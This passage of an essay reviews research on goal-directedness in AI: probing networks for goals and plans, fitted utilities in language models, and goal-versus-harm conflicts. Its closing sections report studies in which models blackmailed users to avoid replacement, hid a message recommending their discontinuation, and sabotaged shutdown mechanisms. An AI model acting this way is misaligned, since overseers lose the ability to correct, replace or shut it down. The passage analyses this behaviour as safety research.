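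In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose effectiveness depends on the patient's blood pressure. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

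For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, A's advantage is known. It helps an extra 20% of all patients, an advantage of 0.2. For the other 60%, the records contain nothing about how either treatment works at the new level. The system might believe that A would help all of them and B none, or the reverse. Its estimate of A's overall advantage could therefore lie anywhere between

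0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose. More records from the original environment would not help. In this example, the observer could predict the choice only if the known advantage were larger than the share of patients the records give no information about.

An observer who doesn't know the system's exact goal can infer less from the records. Suppose the goal is the system's own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the official measure indicates health. The possible range for A's advantage then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two notions are related, the range is −1 to 1, so the records provide no information about A's advantage. CoinRun was such a case, because success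 in training did not limit how far the agents' goal could differ from reaching the coin.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that past behaviour never rules out any choice if the observer knows only that part of the environment will change, but not how. Observing a system in several environments can narrow the range of choices it might make, which supports using intervention tests. These limits on prediction allow for everything a system could believe, however unlikely. An observer with good reason to think the system has learned a simple model of the world could make more definite predictions, but that reason would have to come from something other than the system's behaviour.

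### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One reason it gives is that goals can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. It may want only one ingredient, or it may want to stop being hungry. The same behaviour fits all these goals, and researchers would have to define each one precisely before they could compare them.

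They also object to how researchers model the environment. MacDermott and colleagues' method treats a system as the only decision-maker in its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible choices grows. This seriously limits the method's practical use for AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

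A less convincing objection concerns a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Even random movement takes it there, so the mouse seems to be pursuing the black hole perfectly, yet MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every behaviour a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply, about a similar case, that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, zero is right, because behaviour can't provide such evidence when choices make no difference to the outcome.

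They argue that looking inside the system would not solve the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a second program could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. This does not contradict Xu and Rivera's result, which relied on activity inside a running network.

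Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the framework someone uses to model it. They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents. They are open to the reply that these scores can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions are reasonable.

A stronger reply is that the observer's choice of which goals to compare does not determine the result. To test whether Bea wants the film or the bus ride, an observer can check whether she still catches the bus when it no longer goes to the cinema. Observers with quite different theories of goals would see the same thing. No list of tests could settle every distinction someone might draw, but a particular distinction may still be testable, and many distinctions make no practical difference. In CoinRun,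 it matters a great deal whether an agent wanted a coin at all, but it hardly matters whether it wanted that particular coin or any coin.

This reply does not apply to a bonus that is always cancelled by a later deduction. An agent that adds up its rewards over the whole evening would behave the same with or without that bonus, whatever anyone did to the buses. For an interpretationist, there would be nothing further to discover, because both reward functions explain everything the agent would do equally well. A representational realist could still ask which of them the agent represents, and would have to look inside the agent to find out.

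## Looking for goals inside a trained network

Researchers can examine a trained network's internal states more easily than a brain's, because they can record every number the network computes. These numbers, called activations, change with each input, while the weights, the settings the network learned in training, stay the same.

Researchers study activations with two main tools. They use probes to read information from the activations, and interventions to change them and see how the system's behaviour changes.

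### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network trained on the board game Othello keeps track of the pieces. They run it on many games, record its activations, and label each recording by whether a particular square held a black piece. The probe then learns to predict the label without seeing the game. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum:

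score for an answer = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The *g*s are the activations, and the *w*s are numbers that the probe learns, with a separate set of *w*s for each possible answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on new games, the activations carry information about the square.

However, the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe might compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes trained on the network's raw input. They can also intervene on the network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an Othello study in which researchers replaced the pattern for a black piece with the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves more appropriate to the altered board. Other interventions include patching, which copies activations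 from one run into another, and steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations.

Chalmers links probes and interventions to two kinds of theory about what a state represents. Probes provide evidence of representation on theories based on information, where a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Interventions provide evidence of representation on theories based on use, where what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it produces.

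### Why a goal's location may be only a belief

Suppose a neuroscientist could read the cinema's location from Ana's brain. The reading would work just as well on evenings when she wanted to stay at home, or on a taxi driver with no interest in films, because knowing where the cinema is requires only a descriptive representation. Similarly, a probe that decodes a goal's location from a network's activations may have found only a belief about where the goal is.

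An intervention does not always show whether a state is a goal. If the neuroscientist made Ana believe the cinema was on Mill Street, she would go there by bus, by taxi or on foot. This belief would affect where she ended up through several kinds of behaviour, so it might appear to pass Ward's test for a directive representation. But she would go there only because she also wanted to see the film. If she wanted to avoid the cinema, the same belief would keep her away from Mill Street.

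A directive representation should therefore differ when the agent's goals differ, even if the facts are the same. Changing it should also change which outcome the agent pursues without changing what the agent believes about the world. If the neuroscientist could switch on Ana's desire to see the film, Ana would head to where she already believed the cinema was.

### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. One network was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined what determined where it went.

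Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was one of the three, and it mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps between them. That distance should make no difference to an agent that weighs the cheese against the length of the walk. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

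About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 grids of activations, each 16 × 16, whose positions correspond to places in the maze. In 11 of these grids, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. For 200 mazes, the researchers then replaced the activations in these 11 grids with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

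Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the network to a chosen part of the maze, although it did not always go there, just as it did not always go to real cheese. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, raising the average probability per step of moving directly to the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695 on 13 × 13 mazes. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

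Mini and colleagues describe the 11 grids as part of the network's representation of its goal. But the results fit at least as well with the grids being part of a belief about the cheese's location. The edited network may have gone to a new place because it represented the cheese as being there, just as Ana would go to Mill Street.

Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, the network became much less likely to go to the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector had represented the strength of a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the network go to the cheese more often.

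The network's pursuit of cheese may depend on how its later layers use the cheese's location, and the weights determine that use. Chalmers allows for this possibility by distinguishing attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A search of the activations could therefore miss a goal that never changes.

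### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Like the Q-learner that repeated Ana's trip, the network had no explicit model of what each action would lead to, but it had a memory and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that networks of this type play better when they get extra computation. The improvement could come from planning or from complicated rules of thumb.

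The researchers define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Even probes given only the 32 activations for one square in one layer did far better than probes given the board itself.

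When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. The backward routes resemble the way Ana worked from the film to the bus.

A network could predict its own moves without the predictions affecting what it does. To test for such an effect, Bush and colleagues changed the activations that encoded the plan, and they report that they could make the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen. This is better evidence of a directive representation than the edits in the maze. Changing the encoded cheese location may only have given the network a false belief about the maze, but the arrows are about what the player is going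 to do. They resemble intentions as Millikan describes them, which both direct an action and represent that it will happen.

The individual pushes are less clearly sub-goals. Each is a step towards getting a box to its target, but a set of arrows does not show that the network represents one push as being for the sake of another. One test would be to edit the network's representation of the board so that a target becomes unreachable. If the pushes are sub-goals, all the arrows leading to that target should disappear, including those at the far end of the route.

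### Planning a rhyme

The rhyming evidence that Williams discussed came from one company's model, and other researchers could not repeat the study. *What's the plan?* uses a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It divides planning a rhyme into forward planning, in which the model represents something about the rhyming word before reaching it, and backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

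To change a planned rhyme, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single position at the end of a new first line. The model then wrote the second line without further interference. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes normally did. The effect was substantially weaker only in models that already rhymed badly.

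The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In one couplet, Gemma2 9B would normally have ended a line about soaring with "where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

To check for backward planning more systematically, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, a model should produce the right sound more often than chance only if the rest of the second line makes that sound more likely. All the models did better than chance, and the new rhyme was nearly as predictable from the steered lines as the original rhyme was from ordinary lines.

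The researchers found a similar effect when models answered questions. Steering a model from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made it more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before it reached the noun.

In Gemma2 9B, much of the effect on rhyme came from two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Giving only these two heads the activations they would have had under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of the change in the model's preference between the two endings in the four couplets tested. The same heads contributed little to answering questions, so the model does not seem to use one general mechanism for both kinds of planning.

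These experiments face the same difficulty as the maze. The sound at the end of the first line is a fact about the text, and a pattern taken from lines that rhyme with "pain" may change only how the model represents that fact. The model would then find a rhyme in its usual way. Steering worked most reliably on the last word of the first line, typically in the model's early layers, which supports this explanation.

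One result from the earlier study of Claude is harder to explain this way. The researchers activated a pattern for "green", which did not rhyme, and Claude still ended the line with "green". A mistake about the sound of the first line would be less likely to lead to that particular word.

### A language model that fetches a key

None of these studies tested a sub-goal that the agent could stop needing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It could reason in writing before each move and was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

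The researchers first tested the agent on 300 grids between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15, ranging from open floors to mazes. It chose the best move less often as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers then added keys. In the first kind of grid, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It reached the goal in 100% of runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The second kind had a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. The third kind had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

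| | Key needed | Key useless, no door | Useless key on one of two equal paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% | 67.3% |

The perfect score is weaker evidence of practical inference than it appears, because the researchers gave the model the sub-goal in its instructions. They told it that it had to pick up the key before it could open the door, and that it should fetch the key first if a door blocked its path, so it only had to notice that there was a door. To test whether the model could infer the sub-goal, the researchers would have had to explain only what keys and doors do and let the model work out that it needed the key first.

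Removing the door, like having a friend bring the film round, makes the means unnecessary. The model left the key alone in 83% of runs, which is what an agent that wanted the key only as a means would do. The other 17% do not show that it had come to want keys for their own sake, because it picked up a key automatically when it entered the key's square, and some of these pickups may have been accidental.

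On the grids with two paths, picking up the key did not require a longer route, so a slight attraction to the key would have been enough to determine which path the model took. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of text about games in its training data. The instructions may also have contributed by stressing the importance of keys.

### What the probes found before and after reasoning

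Arghal and colleagues next probed the model's activations at two moments, just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished. They used only grids with a goal and no keys. One probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers applied it to every square to produce a rough map of the grid.

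A linear probe labelled only 39.1% of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, but a small neural network reached 75.7%. The map often showed several squares around the goal as the goal. The square rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The map showed walls much less reliably.

The researchers had another probe predict the model's next ten moves all at once, because a probe that used its earlier predictions to guess later ones might construct a sensible route that the model had not represented. The results changed after the model had reasoned.

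| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.16 steps on average | Off by 2.67 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Random guessing would predict the next move 25% of the time. The probe was also better at predicting the next two, three or four moves from the activations after reasoning than from those before it. For five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, but it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, though that is easy to beat because a route through a grid often continues in the same direction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the grid's layout towards choosing the next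 move.

The maps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe recovered. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. Some of these matches could be chance, since more than one move is often optimal. The model must also have used information the probe missed, because about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the recovered maps.

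The researchers then copied activations between runs that differed in where the goal or the model was on the grid. Replacing the activations in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the description is close to showing the model a different grid, so this result does not locate a goal inside the model.

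These results are good evidence that the model represents where the goal is and something about its next few moves. The researchers did not probe it on the grids with keys, so the results are not evidence that it represents the key as a sub-goal. A probe could test whether the model represents a key differently when there is a door to open, and whether the difference disappears once the model has the key. The researchers also always told the model to reach the goal square. If they had told it to avoid that square in some runs, they could have looked for a state that changed with the instruction while the map stayed the same.

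### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that the cinema is open or wanting to be there by eight. He calls this "propositional interpretability". Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. These entries have the same form as Ana's inference from the film to the bus.

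The three entries alone would not show that the program wants to move its queen because it wants to win. Chalmers proposes an extension called "reason logging", which would record when one attitude played a substantial part in producing another. An observer would need such a record to tell a sub-goal from a final goal with the same content.

Existing methods fall well short of this. Probes have to learn from examples with known answers. Researchers can check whether a square on a game board holds a black piece, but they have no independent record of a network's goals, so Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals. Researchers could try to solve this by training a network to have a chosen goal and then testing whether a probe can find it. Even if the probe succeeded, it might miss an unintended goal, since the network might encode that goal differently.

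Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts in a network without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activations with a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and when they strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and humans would be active both in a system that represented "kill humans" and in one that represented "don't kill humans". Even if researchers could identify the complete proposition, they would still need to find out whether the system wants it, fears it or merely supposes it.

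A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and may state the model's goals outright. Chalmers's main concern is that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer and may omit important attitudes.

Critics may object that AI systems have no minds and so no attitudes to log. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, such as a temperature of 70 degrees. The broader notion makes the project easier to begin, but it also means that a log entry alone would not show that a system has anything like Ana's desires.

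### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers cannot identify attitudes from internal states without observing what a system does in a wide range of settings. They criticise a common method of listing the typical features of a belief, desire or intention and then looking for an internal state that has them.

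One problem is that the results depend on which concepts researchers choose to look for. In Othello, probes gave very different results when researchers classified squares relative to the player whose turn it was instead of by colour. A probe trained to recognise true statements might instead have learned to recognise statements that experts widely believe.

A second problem is that different attitudes can look alike in a narrow test. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. Ana may believe the bus will probably be on time but accept that it will be late, so she leaves home early. If arriving late didn't matter, she would stop acting as if the bus would be late, but her belief would stay the same. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to detect this difference, and that observers have to vary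 what is at stake and see what changes.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Williams thought Claude was not fully committed to "rabbit" because other possible rhymes still influenced the line. They reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. If Ana walks to the bus stop past a taxi rank in case the bus does not come, she still intends to take the bus. It is hard to tell from a single couplet whether Claude was doing something similar.

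Their argument draws on a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the scientists learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey affect only a small area of the body. When they tested signals confined to a small area in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

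For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the natural environment. They propose varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. On this approach, a researcher who found a state in GPT-OSS-20B that seemed to represent the key as a sub-goal would also have to check what that state did outside a grid. If the state was equally active when the model wrote a story about a locked house, it might represent only the idea that keys open doors.

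This is a strong argument against relying on a few artificial examples, because sub-goals and final goals differ mainly in how they respond when circumstances change. It is a weaker argument against internal methods themselves, since researchers can use probes and interventions in many settings too. Friedman and Duede accept that these methods can produce important results and that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer. Such a model could pass every behavioural test it recognised, and a probe that had proved reliable in ordinary conversations might then be the only evidence of another goal.

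## How language models rank conflicting goals and adopt sub-goals

Language models face both of Ana's problems. When a user wants an answer that the developer's rules discourage, the model has to favour the user or the rules. A model with a long task also has to find steps that would complete it. Most of the evidence about ranking comes from experiments that make models choose between two options. The evidence about sub-goals comes mainly from experiments in which something threatens to stop a model before it achieves its assigned goal.

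### Fitting strengths to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each state.

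The researchers then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. Suppose a language model's average utility for seeing a film is 1 higher than for finishing a report, and the combined spread is also 1. It should then choose the film 84% of the time. With a gap of 2, it should do so 98% of the time. The method therefore infers how much stronger one preference is from how rarely the choice goes the other way.

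Larger models' choices fit this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. A linear probe could also recover the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

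Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems. But their method averages each model's choices over the two orders in which a pair of outcomes can be presented, and this can hide instability. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so the method would record it as indifferent between them, just as it would a model that valued both equally.

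### Testing for likelihood and for means

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed choices between lotteries to construct a numerical utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues had already derived a scale from the inconsistency in the models' choices, so they could use lotteries to test it. They offered options such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", fitted a utility to each lottery as they would for any other outcome, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. The difference was smaller in larger models.

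A model might pass this test by recognising a textbook sum, so the researchers also used events whose odds the model had to estimate. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should roughly equal its average utility for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances. The discrepancy was again smaller in larger models. These results suggest that larger models' stated choices roughly follow the rule of strength times likelihood. They also weaken the objection that fitted strengths are empty, because strengths inferred from one set of choices predicted another set.

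The researchers wrote 20 scenarios to test whether models value a state for what it leads to. Each scenario had two starting states and two endings, one good and one bad. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending had a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should have utilities of 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

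Mazeika and colleagues think this suggests that goal-directed planning is emerging, but a model could pass the test without planning. The Q-learner that repeated Ana's trip could not make practical inferences, yet it also assigned leaving home a value that came from the film. A language model that had learned from many stories how things usually turn out might likewise rate a promising start highly.

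### How the setting changes a choice

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in more detail. They combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts in which the model could protect a goal only by doing harm. Separately, they had the model compare the goals with each other and the harms with each other, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity.

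The model then answered each conflict with a single letter. The researchers measured the "margin", the network's internal score for the harmful answer minus its score for refusing, and tried to predict it with a simple formula:

margin ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

The formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Allowing a goal's effect to depend on which harm it was paired with barely improved the prediction. The model thus behaved much as if it weighed goals and harms on a common scale, even though none of the comparisons behind the scores was between a goal and a harm. The formula has no term for the likelihood of success because the harmful action always saved the goal.

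A change of setting moved these choices a long way. When Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, the new margins followed the line

new margin ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × old margin

A conflict with a margin of 5 when posed as a bare question has a 99% chance of a harmful answer. In a scenario, its margin would be about −2, which means a 12% chance. The conflicts stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so the bare question still gives some idea of which ones are riskiest, but it poorly predicts what the model will choose in any one of them.

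Ana also changed her choice when the bus company cancelled her bus, but that news affected only one of her goals. The scenarios moved almost every conflict towards refusal by a similar amount, which looks more like a general effect of the fictional setting than a response to new facts about particular goals.

### Conflicts between values

To influence how models rank values, developers write specifications, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that these documents don't settle. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that brought the values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for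 a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). In a set of more than 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. Priorities often differed by developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models tended to put emotional depth first, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

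Zhang and colleagues then tested whether five OpenAI models followed the company's published specification. The table shows how often they complied in random samples of 1,000 scenarios.

| | All five complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any scenario | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios where OpenAI's models strongly disagreed | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, and the researchers found examples where they did. The figures are approximate because any two of the three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time.

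*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to decide which principle takes priority. A model can therefore learn a ranking that isn't written in any document. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' study describe which value an answer favours, which is enough for an interpretationist to attribute a ranking to the model, but they do not show that the model compared the two values before answering.

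### Whether stated and acted-on rankings agree

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their fitted utilities predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. This is well above the rate expected from choosing at random among many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict many answers.

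Jaipersaud and Creager found much closer agreement between a model's choice and its action when the action came straight after the choice. They had Qwen pick a letter and then call one of two software tools. To see what the model would do after answers it rarely gave, they also inserted letters themselves. Qwen called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal.

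Because this was true even of inserted letters, the result may mainly show that the model acts consistently with whatever choice appears in its transcript. If so, a written choice would help the model commit to one option, but the result would not show that the model had the same ranking before it wrote anything.

The format of the action also affected how often Qwen chose harm. In the same fictional scenarios with the same goals, it chose harm in 48% of runs when it described its next action in a sentence and in 74% when it had to call one of five tools. It reached a decision about equally often in both formats, so the increase came from a higher rate of harm among the runs where it decided. Someone who asked the model what it would do would therefore underestimate how often it would do harm with a tool.

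*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an even wider gap. Models did not produce better work when offered outcomes they had ranked highly, even when they could reason first, although other cues did change the quality of their output. The paper concludes that forced choices do not reveal desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, so an alarming preference may not be dangerous.

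Wanting to see a film would not make Ana work harder either, unless she believed that doing so would get her to the film. A model that doubted the offer might care about the outcome and still make no extra effort. Even so, a utility that predicts what a model picks from a list may be of little use in predicting what it will work towards.

### When the model has to find the means itself

The key-and-door experiment did not show whether GPT-OSS-20B could infer a sub-goal, because the instructions supplied one. Jaipersaud and Creager came closer to testing this by placing their 94 conflicts in a simulated office mailbox. In one version, the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect Qwen's goal. In another, the model had the same messages open but had to infer what would protect the goal. In the last, it also had to find the messages.

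The harmful-action rate fell from 45% to 25% and then to 3%. In the runs with the 3% rate, the model declined to do harm only about 13% of the time. In the other 84%, it neither did harm nor declined to.

The drop from 45% to 25% is what we would expect if Qwen often failed to make the practical inference. But telling a model that an action is the only way to succeed may also sound like encouragement to take it, which could explain the drop instead. A version that stated the connection and said the action was forbidden would help separate these explanations.

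### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes take harmful actions in simulated workplaces. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall scenarios in which a model with an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. The 2025 study found that harmful behaviour was made more common by a conflict between the model's goal and what the people around it wanted, and also by a threat to the model, which can occur without such a conflict and vice versa.

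There are at least four ways to explain such behaviour:

- *A final goal.* The model wants to keep running for its own sake. It should resist replacement even by a system that would pursue the same assigned goal equally well.
- *An inferred sub-goal.* The model wants to achieve its assigned goal and concludes that it has to stay in place. It should stop resisting if staying would no longer help.
- *Role-play.* The model is continuing a story about a threatened AI. Its behaviour should depend on how the story reads more than on what the blackmail would achieve.
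- *Misread instructions.* The model takes its assigned goal to override the company's other wishes. A clear statement of priorities should stop it.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested some of these predictions with 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They built 11 settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently, collected 628,653 samples, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

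Giving the model a goal and making that goal conflict with what people wanted were among the changes with the largest effects on misbehaviour. Of the significant effects these two changes had, 92% were increases. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, which is evidence against a strong final goal of survival. A model with that goal should respond to threats whatever its other goals are.

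Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference to what the models did. This fits poorly with both the sub-goal explanation and the idea that survival is a final goal, because an agent that hides a message to stay in place should leave it alone when hiding it would achieve nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent features of a story than to the consequences of their actions.

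However, many settings described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the information about whether an action would work was often subtler. The models may have missed it, and if so, they had no reason to drop the sub-goal.

Explicit instructions against misbehaviour also had a large effect, as the misreading explanation predicts. But a model that understood its instructions perfectly and gave them more weight would respond the same way.

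Some of what the study counts as misbehaviour was mild. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict between the assistant's goal and the user's, but often asked for clarification before sending anything when there was one. The researchers think the models may have had a harmless reason for asking, since it makes sense to check with the user when there is more tension.

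### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported a simpler case of apparent self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did this depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown and where those instructions appeared.

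Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasons with a similar experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to call a command to get each of several maths problems, then submit all its answers. On the third call, it received a notice that the next call would shut down the machine. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that call straight away, so saving its work first counted as resistance. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

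| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

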